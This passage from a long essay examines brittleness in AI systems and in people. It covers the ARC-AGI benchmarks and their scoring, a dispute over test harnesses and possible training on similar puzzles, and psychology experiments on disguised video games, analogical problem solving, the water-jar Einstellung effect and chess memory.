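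Golikov and colleagues blame attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next. The models they examined still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the first three problems while working on the fourth. This may well be a distraction, but the first three problems and their solutions must have filled much of the text, so the share is not obviously large. Attention is also hard to interpret. When Zhu and colleagues reduced a model's attention to misspelled words, its accuracy fell, because it had been using fragments of those words to identify them.

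### Pattern-matching or "strange intelligence"

A model that solves competition problems but miscounts kiwis is puzzling, because a person who could solve those problems would count the kiwis correctly. Mirzadeh and colleagues take the mistake as a sign that the models do not reason at all but reproduce steps that resemble those in their training data. Gary Marcus, who used the story of the lost wallet to criticise an earlier generation of programs, has argued for more than two decades that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples. On this view, the models' success on hard problems is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from the same imitation of training data that the easy mistakes expose.

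Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has tested the idea on people as well as models. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis used puzzles such as "If *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become?" The answer is *ijkm*. They then repeated the puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, which they showed to the solver. People did about as well as before, but OpenAI's GPT models did much worse. This comparison is stronger evidence than the kiwi problem because it shows that the change was minor for humans.

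Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that finding the next letter in a scrambled alphabet requires counting along a list, which these models did badly. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the puzzles about as well as people. If they are right, the models understood the analogy but failed at counting, which people do so easily that they don't notice it. Phi-2 seems to have failed in the same way, choosing the right calculations but being unable to do them.

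The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call this kind of uneven ability "strange intelligence". They argue that intelligence is not a single quantity, so an AI system might be brilliant at some things and hopeless at others that seem easier to us. On this view, neither a silly mistake nor a high score on one test would prove whether a system has general intelligence. People have odd gaps too. Some answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's.

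The weakness of this position is that it can explain almost any mistake after the fact. It is more useful when someone can identify the weak step in advance. If a model fails because of tokens or arithmetic, unscrambling the text or giving it a calculator should fix the problem. If it has only learned patterns, it should fail more often as questions become less familiar, and a calculator should make little difference.

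Długosz and colleagues' reruns come close to such a test, and the results varied by model. Phi-2's losses disappeared when it could run code. The small Gemma 2B did better when its answers had to list the quantities first, so it may have been mixing up which number belonged to what. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the researchers could find no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. Llama 3 8B often returned nothing at all when they changed the format of the worked examples, and they suspect it couldn't follow the new format and do the mathematics at the same time.

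## ARC-AGI: tests made of tasks the solver has not seen

The altered mathematics problems still resembled problems that language models had been trained on. François Chollet wanted a test made entirely of tasks that neither the program nor its builders had seen. He published the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, has since released two harder tests, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026 no leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September one model had scored 62.7%, and the same model scored 99.9% when different software connected it to the test.

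### Two ways to buy a skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a builder can give a system that skill, for example by programming in the necessary knowledge. If an engineer works out how to solve a type of IQ-test question and programs the solution, the program will do well on those questions, but only the engineer has shown intelligence.

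The other way is to add data. Chollet imagines a table that lists situations in a video game with a good move for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and makes the same move. With enough entries, it could play any given video game well, but more entries would never help it with anything else. His real example, OpenAI Five, beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of getting access to it.

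Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Of two systems with the same prior knowledge and experience, the more intelligent one gains more skill across a range of tasks that differ from what it already knows. If two people who know no similar games reach the same standard at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after a thousand, the first learned far more efficiently. People have to learn chess, so skill at it is good evidence of a person's intelligence, but a chess program may not have had to learn it.

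A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence, in the everyday sense, is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That seems fair, and this narrower claim is enough for studying brittleness.

Chollet also distinguishes levels of generalisation:

- Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution, such as new photographs of cats and dogs.
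- Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the builders could not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would have it.
- Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet thought that only people and perhaps some other animals could do this.

The X-ray networks generalised locally when they read images of new patients from their own hospital, but they often did less well on images from other hospitals. Chollet adds that a test should consider what both the system and its developers had seen. Watson's rhyming clues were new to Watson, but its engineers knew that type of clue and had prepared for it. A test of broader generalisation therefore has to keep its tasks secret from developers too.

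### Counting holes

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and 2 usually gives two to five examples. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the second grid for a new case. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, print a puzzle about shapes with holes. The following version uses the same rule but invented details.

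The first example has a blue rectangle with one hole, a red one with two and a green one with three along the top of the grid. Below them are three grey shapes. In the output, the shape with one hole turns blue, the one with two turns red, and the one with three turns green. So far, the rule could be that one hole always means blue. It could also involve size, if the blue shape is the smallest.

The second example has different rectangles at the top: a yellow one with one hole and a green one with two. In the output, a large shape with one hole is yellow and a small shape with two holes is green, which rules out both guesses. The rectangles are a key, and the rule is to count a shape's holes, find the rectangle with the same number, and copy its colour.

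In the test grid, the key includes a red rectangle with four holes, and one of the grey shapes also has four holes, so the correct answer is to colour that shape red. None of the examples had a shape with four holes, and any that used red used it only for two holes. A solver needs to recognise objects, count and know what a hole is, but doesn't need language or knowledge of the world. Chollet and colleagues say that puzzles like this one, which define their own symbols, have been a major challenge for leading AI systems.

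### Why ARC-AGI-1 needed a successor

The score on the first two tests is the percentage of tasks solved. The original human baseline on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks came from only two people, who scored 97% and 98%.

The program that won the first competition, in 2020, scored 20% by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Other entrants used similar searches, and together they solved 49% of the private tasks, so a method that Chollet and colleagues don't regard as intelligent could solve nearly half the test. The organisers also used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions and gave out about 10,000 scores. Entrants could learn a little from each score about which changes to a program worked on those tasks.

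Making language models more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024 did little to improve scores on ARC-AGI, and the best scores stayed around 34%. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) reported a rise from 33% to 55.5% in one year's competition. Two methods contributed most. In test-time training, a model adjusts its parameters while working on a new puzzle, using the examples that come with it. The other uses a neural network to guide a search for a program that solves the puzzle.

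ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules harder to find by brute force. Most tasks in ARC-AGI-1 had one main rule, such as "objects fall down". In one ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver must cut out a framed area, resize several coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. Chollet and colleagues treat scores under 5% as little more than noise.

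ARC-AGI-2 was also tested on people more rigorously than the first version. Over three rounds, 407 members of the public tried candidate tasks in 90-minute sessions. They were paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. Every task in the final test sets was solved by at least two participants, which is the basis for the claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. That figure describes the group as a whole. On average, people succeeded on 75% of their attempts at a task. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* puts the average test-taker's score at 60%.

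### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, the model is told in its prompt only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to submit its moves. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

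Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

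A preview in 2025 had shown that counting completed levels was not enough, because a program could complete many of them without learning anything. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, wrote a program that kept track of the screens it had reached and systematically tried more actions. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six games and did much better than the language models.

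The full version therefore scores efficiency. If people typically need $h$ actions to complete a level and the model needs $a$, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap that allows a small bonus for beating people. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each one.

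Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts once and the fifth five times, for a total of 15. Suppose a model matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} = 0.15,$$

or 15%, although it completed three of the five levels. The 0.50% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at the March 2026 release was still dismal. A model that completed only the easy first level of every such game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored 6.7%.

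To set the human baseline, ARC Prize invited 486 people to a testing centre in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games, with ten people per game. It considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of its ten players completed every level on their first attempt. For each level, $h$ is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values when there are two. People who got stuck don't affect $h$, so on hard levels it describes the better players.

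This baseline is easier to match than the first one. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that in March 2026 ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of the ten players. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score on that scale, 0.37%. The 0.50% score comes from the revised scoring in April.

OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that people solve 100% of the games does not describe a typical player. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is more informative than the 100%. The designers also chose tasks to be easy for people and hard for AI, which partly explains AI's low scores on a new version.

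### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The table gives some of the main results. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are for the semi-private games, run with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that sends each screen to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | 20% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, most computation | 88% | – | – |
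| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 53% | 3.0% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | above 90% | above 90% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 62.7% |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures are from the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, in which Alberto called the 7.8% both scandalously good and scandalously bad. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model's results, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September result.

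The ARC-AGI-3 scores are not all strictly comparable. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation changed the standard prompt when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%. In the new prompt, the foundation explicitly invites models to write notes for their next move. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. But it planned to keep the new prompt, so the change shouldn't explain the rise after Opus 4.8.

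### The harness dispute

In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the standard harness was holding its model back. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A person in that position would have to work out the game again on every turn.

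OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the harder semi-private games. On those games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness, rather than 13.3%. The comparison therefore can't show which model was better.

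ARC Prize had good reason to be suspicious of special software. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. In Chollet's terms, the first score came from the researchers' own knowledge of the games. In his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder also reports, Chollet said that software custom-made for the test was not allowed. General settings that any customer could use were acceptable, provided that ARC Prize reported them along with the cost.

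ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its "Provider Adapter" harness lets the model use OpenAI's methods for keeping its reasoning and compacting long records. These are the scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
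| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. TNW also admits that its earlier coverage, like many other reports, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

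The headline is overstated, however. According to ARC Prize, the adapter preserves what the model has worked out but does not supply strategies for the games. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help and scored only 38.3% on easier games. So memory makes a large difference to Astra's score, but most of the gap between the two models' scores must come from the models themselves.

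The standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to win under them. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

### Practice on similar puzzles

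The foundation's paper describes how a developer can prepare a model for ARC-AGI without seeing the private tasks. The developer has the model invent and solve similar puzzles, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, a new one will probably resemble one the model has already trained on, so the model can reuse steps of reasoning the way Chollet's lookup table reuses stored moves.

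ARC Prize believes this has happened with the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. The winners of its 2025 competition did something similar openly and reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model. The evidence about commercial models is more circumstantial. ARC Prize gives models the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentions neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This strongly suggests the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but it could have picked up the colours from public puzzles and online discussions without training on millions of new puzzles.

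According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning, while Anthropic had not explained it. Anthropic developed the model after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so the most useful evidence comes from a different set of games. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

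This pattern fits training on games of the same genre, as Ning thinks, but a single private collection is limited evidence, and his test cannot identify what Anthropic used. The same experiment would be worth running with Astra, because its score on ARC-AGI-3 leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

### Paying for more computation

Some of the early success came from extra computation. In December 2024 a preview of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task. Spending about $20,000 per task raised the score to 88%, a gain of 12 percentage points for a hundred times the cost. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

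Cost is a weaker explanation of what happened afterwards. Alberto describes GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per task on the first two tests as negligible, even though it scored above 90%. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's best run cost about $475 per game with the standard harness and about $342 with the adapter. Among the runs with the standard harness, the one at maximum effort was also the cheapest. People were still far cheaper, since ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

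Thinking for longer is not necessarily cheating, since people also need more time for ARC-AGI-2 than for ARC-AGI-1. Replacing insight with a huge number of guesses would count against a model, though, and ARC-AGI-3 penalises this when the guesses are moves in the game.

### What Astra did in the games

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to win, and acknowledges it was wrong. Once a leading model works out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

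Astra's notes also suggest that it was working out rules. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which steps had to come next, such as extending one mechanism before retracting another. Opus 5 had similarly written equations for reflections. Blind search is unlikely to produce notes like these, but long practice on other puzzle games could, by teaching a model to look for controls, movable objects and goals.

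In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says the model effectively reached human parity on the test. In its own analysis, ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The test's games all have fixed rules, a definite way to win and the same small set of controls, while real life is much more open-ended.

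On Chollet's scale, the results look like broad generalisation within one kind of game. Astra could handle unfamiliar games without being told the rules, which is far more than MYCIN or the reading programs could do outside their usual tasks. To show extreme generalisation, Astra would have to succeed at tasks that resemble neither these games nor anything else its developers had prepared it for.

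## How people learn an unfamiliar game, and where human adaptation stops

The people who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 had no instructions either, but they already knew a lot about games and objects. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), by redrawing one game to make parts of that knowledge unusable.

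### The same game in disguise

In the original game, a small figure runs along platforms, climbs ladders, picks up a key and takes it to a door. If the figure touches a pink monster, jumps on spikes or falls off the lowest platform, it dies and the game starts again. The researchers asked players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't mention the key or the door. Players had up to 30 minutes and got $1 for finishing.

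Different versions changed how things looked, how the ladders worked, which way gravity pulled or what the arrow keys did, but the underlying layout and the shortest route stayed the same. For each version the researchers recruited 120 people online, and nobody played twice.

| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than in the original |
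| Screen turned 90°, so things fall sideways | about 3 | more than in the original |
| Ladders need an odd sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects drawn with misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
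| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Objects, platforms and ladders all disguised | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 players did, so people had evidently used the pictures to work out what to do. They could still see that each block was an object and investigate it. The decoys removed that help too, because they covered every spot on the platforms and most did nothing.

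Players took 6.1 minutes when the pictures were misleading, compared with 4.3 when the objects were plain blocks. In the misleading version, coins and ice creams killed the player, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. Players followed these misleading cues much as a network relies on a shortcut. But they could correct their mistakes as they played, which the X-ray networks could not, and the mistakes mainly led to a few extra minutes and deaths.

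Players learned a single consistent change fairly easily. Reversing the arrow keys slowed them by only about a minute, even though it contradicted years of habit. Learning was much harder when every platform looked different, because a player who found out that one texture could support the figure learned nothing about the next platform.

With everything disguised, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment to $2.25. If the average time of 20 minutes covers only those who finished, it understates the difficulty. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and had great trouble finishing it themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

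### A learner that starts from nothing

The disguised games might simply have been harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. It started with no knowledge of keys, ladders or monsters. If the disguises had made the picture harder for any learner to process, they should have slowed the agent too.

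The main game was too large for the agents of the time, so the researchers used a smaller one in which a robot has to reach a princess. Even there, a standard learning program was not close to finishing after 10 million steps. The researchers switched to an agent with an added incentive to explore. This agent did about equally well when they hid the meaning of the objects, the objects themselves, or which surfaces could be walked on and climbed.

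The agent needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Its neural network was convolutional, which means it applied the same pattern detectors across the whole screen. Even this agent therefore had a little prior knowledge, since its designers had built in the assumption that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears.

The comparison is good evidence that the disguises slowed people mainly by making their knowledge useless. It isn't conclusive, because the agent played a smaller game and the researchers averaged only five runs per version, all successful. With so few runs, they could have missed a moderate slowdown in the agent.

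In a separate comparison on the small game, 40 people finished the normal version in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. (That is about 50 actions a second, so the game must have counted a held key many times.) Another 40 people played a version with new textures and needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions. The agent needed about 4 million actions for either version.

The new textures cut the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. Even the smaller factor doesn't measure how much better people are at learning, because the players could still rely on other knowledge. For example, they knew that things fall down, that the left arrow usually means left, and that games have goals. The gap also doesn't hold for all current AI systems. GPT-6 Astra, which has a great deal of knowledge from its training, usually needed fewer moves than the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3's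 games.

Much of people's speed in learning a new game therefore comes from prior knowledge that also holds in the game. The researchers also noticed that the most useful knowledge is roughly what babies acquire first. Infants have some notion of an object at about two months, start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at about 18 to 24 months. The parallel is suggestive, but the evidence about which knowledge is most useful comes from one game.

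Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in the empty space around a robot and a princess. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. The players' choice was wrong for this game but sensible, because wandering at random is usually a bad strategy and they had no reason to expect hidden rewards.

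### A fortress and a tumour

Useful knowledge doesn't help if you fail to think of it. Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested this in *Analogical Problem Solving* with a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions at once, so that they combine only at the tumour.

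Before attempting the puzzle, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Every road to it has mines that a large force would set off but a small group would not. The general divides his army into small groups and sends one down each road so that they all arrive together.

In one experiment, the researchers told students that the story might contain a hint. Of the 47 who read it, 76% found at least the main part of the solution, compared with 8% of 50 students who read no story. Another group read a version in which the general divides his army in the same way, but to stage a parade, so his problem no longer resembles the doctor's. Of those students, 49% solved the puzzle.

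A later experiment withheld the hint from some students. All 27 participants memorised three stories, one of them about the fortress, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the tumour puzzle. Of the 12 students told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it (92%), compared with only 3 of the 15 who got no hint (20%). Two of those three gave partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories.

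Students without the hint remembered the fortress story about as well as those with it, recalling an average of 33.5 of its 43 statements compared with 32.1. They faced a test close to the one suggested earlier for a system like Cyc, which would have to use the relevant facts without being told to. Most of them failed to use the story, even though they had only three to choose from.

The groups were small, and the students had some reason to treat a memory test and a puzzle as unrelated. When the fortress was the only story, 43% of 37 students solved the puzzle before any hint, and 76% had solved it by the end. Leaving out the distracting stories may therefore help, although the difference between 43% and 20% was not statistically significant. The benefit of the hint seems reliable, since Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the experiment at Purdue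 University and again found that students with a hint did significantly better.

Students who read the fortress story also proposed fewer other solutions, an average of 1.17 compared with 2.12 for those who read nothing. An unsuitable analogy could also lead students to a bad answer. When students first had to invent their own plan for the general, many proposed sending small groups down one road one after another. Of those, 42% went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, which would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour, compared with 14% of the others.

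### Too much practice with water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins (1942) showed that practice can make people overlook an easy solution. In his puzzles, people measure out a target amount of water using three jars. For example, if jars A, B and C hold 20, 60 and 5 litres and the target is 30, you can fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 60 − 20 − 5 − 5 = 30.

After several puzzles that require this method, people get one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling the first jar and pouring off enough to fill the third (23 − 3 = 20). *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that Luchins's college freshmen used the long method for 77% of their solutions to the first two such puzzles. This effect is called *Einstellung*, a German word for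 a mental set.

Luchins believed that practice puzzles beyond the first made no difference, but he published no systematic evidence for this. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice puzzles. The students then did two puzzles solvable by either the practiced method or a shorter one, one solvable only by the shorter method, and two more solvable by either.

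| Practice puzzles | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both of the first two | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the puzzle that needs the short method | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

A single practice puzzle was enough to make most students miss the short method. The groups averaged only 13 or 14 people, so the small rises and falls within a row mean little, but the overall decline is clear.

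Shulman raised a good objection to the usual interpretation. Someone who has practised the long method can apply it in seconds, and might take longer if they stopped to look for a better one. Nearly everyone in the later study also solved the puzzles where both methods worked, so sticking with a habit on these puzzles is hardly a failure to adapt.

The puzzle that needs the short method is more worrying, because the long method gives the wrong amount. Of the students with no practice, 95% solved this puzzle, but after 40 practice puzzles only 43% did. These students had become faster at the practised method, averaging 18 seconds on their last practice puzzle, compared with 32 seconds for students who did only one. An ordinary test on more puzzles like the practice ones would therefore have shown an improvement.

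People can often break the habit if someone warns them. When Luchins told his subjects "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). As with the tumour puzzle, many people could solve the problem but needed someone else to prompt them. Thinking aloud doesn't seem to help, since Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020) found in *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?* that it did not change the size of the Einstellung effect.

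### Chess pieces in the wrong places

Years of practice produce a much more impressive skill in chess, but part of that skill is just as tied to familiar cases. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave three players five seconds to look at each position, then asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the good amateur about 8, and the beginner about 4.

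Then the researchers put the same pieces on random squares. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage. He therefore didn't have an exceptional memory for where objects are. He also complained that some of the real positions looked "unreasonable".

Chase and Simon explain the result with chunks, groups of pieces that a player recognises as a unit. If short-term memory holds about five items, a beginner can remember roughly five single pieces, while a master who recognises groups of four or five can remember 20 or more. The timing gives this some support, since the players put pieces down in quick bursts with pauses between them, as they would if each burst were a chunk.

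The experiment tested only one master, which is very little evidence, although the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had earlier found the same pattern with other strong players. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* reports that later research found masters have a small advantage on random boards, contrary to the earlier claim that they have none. The experiment also tested memory rather than play, and nobody needs to memorise random boards. It shows how much the master's skill depends on the kinds of position he has met before, but it doesn't show that he would be helpless in a strange one.

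### Are people general?

These results could support either side of a current argument about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun calls human generality an illusion, and he and three other researchers make that case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026). They argue that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks for which they evolved.

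They think the usual view is circular, because it defines generality by what people can do and then finds that people have it. Computers mastered chess long before they could walk well, even though walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard. They conclude that what feels easy to us mostly reflects what our ancestors needed to survive. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a program that isn't very hard to write. We call him good because we compare him with other people. In the same way, we don't notice that we can't navigate by echoes as some animals do.

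Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

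The opposing view appears in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. It predates the paper, so it isn't a direct reply. A falcon would drown in the sea and a whale can't fly, but people have built machines that fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales. Our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so evolution can't have given us special instincts for building submarines.

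On this account, generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't play checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo, a later program for the board game Go, were more general because they could also learn chess and Atari games, but they couldn't fetch milk from a shop. People are far more general than either. According to the supplement, nobody has a mature formal theory of what generality is or how to measure it.

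The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Both say human intelligence is not universal, using chess as the example. Both accept that people can learn a remarkable range of things, and would judge a mind by how it learns rather than by how many skills it already has. They disagree about whether it is reasonable to call this ability "general" and how far evolution limits it.

The first disagreement is mostly about what the word "general" means. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field, but if a thing has to be universal to count as general, the word is useless because nothing qualifies. Carlsen's losses to computers are also evidence about how well people can play chess, not about whether they can learn it, and a program that beats him may be unable to learn anything else.

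The second disagreement is about facts, but it is hard to test because nobody has said in advance which tasks lie inside the evolved range. If designing a moon rocket counts as inside that range, because engineers use the planning and spatial reasoning that their ancestors needed, then almost any human achievement would too. The disguised game is closer to a test. When its appearance no longer matched what people know about objects, they became about eleven times slower, which supports the idea that fast human learning depends on a familiar kind of world. But many of them still finished, knowing that things fall down and what the arrow keys do, and memorising much of the rest.

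Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing artificial general intelligence as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. But learning speed can differ even when the ability to learn doesn't. In the game experiment, people recruited in the same way took 1.8 minutes to finish one version and 20 minutes to finish another. Chollet's definition of intelligence deals with this by comparing learners who have the same prior knowledge and experience, though establishing what a person or a language model already knows is much harder than timing them.

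## What the failures have in common and which explanations fit

In all eight cases so far, a way of answering that had worked well stopped working, and the system or person often kept using it. The cases have little else in common, and this pattern is close to the definition of brittleness, so the differences between them are more useful.

| Case | What changed | What the answers relied on | Any sign of trouble? | Who put it right |
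|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Cholera, a new bacterium, a dead patient | Rules for choosing an antibiotic | It rejected unknown words but gave the cholera advice without warning | Programmers, by adding rules |
| X-ray networks | The hospital | Signs of disease mixed with signs of the hospital | Hardly any | Researchers, by retraining or moving thresholds |
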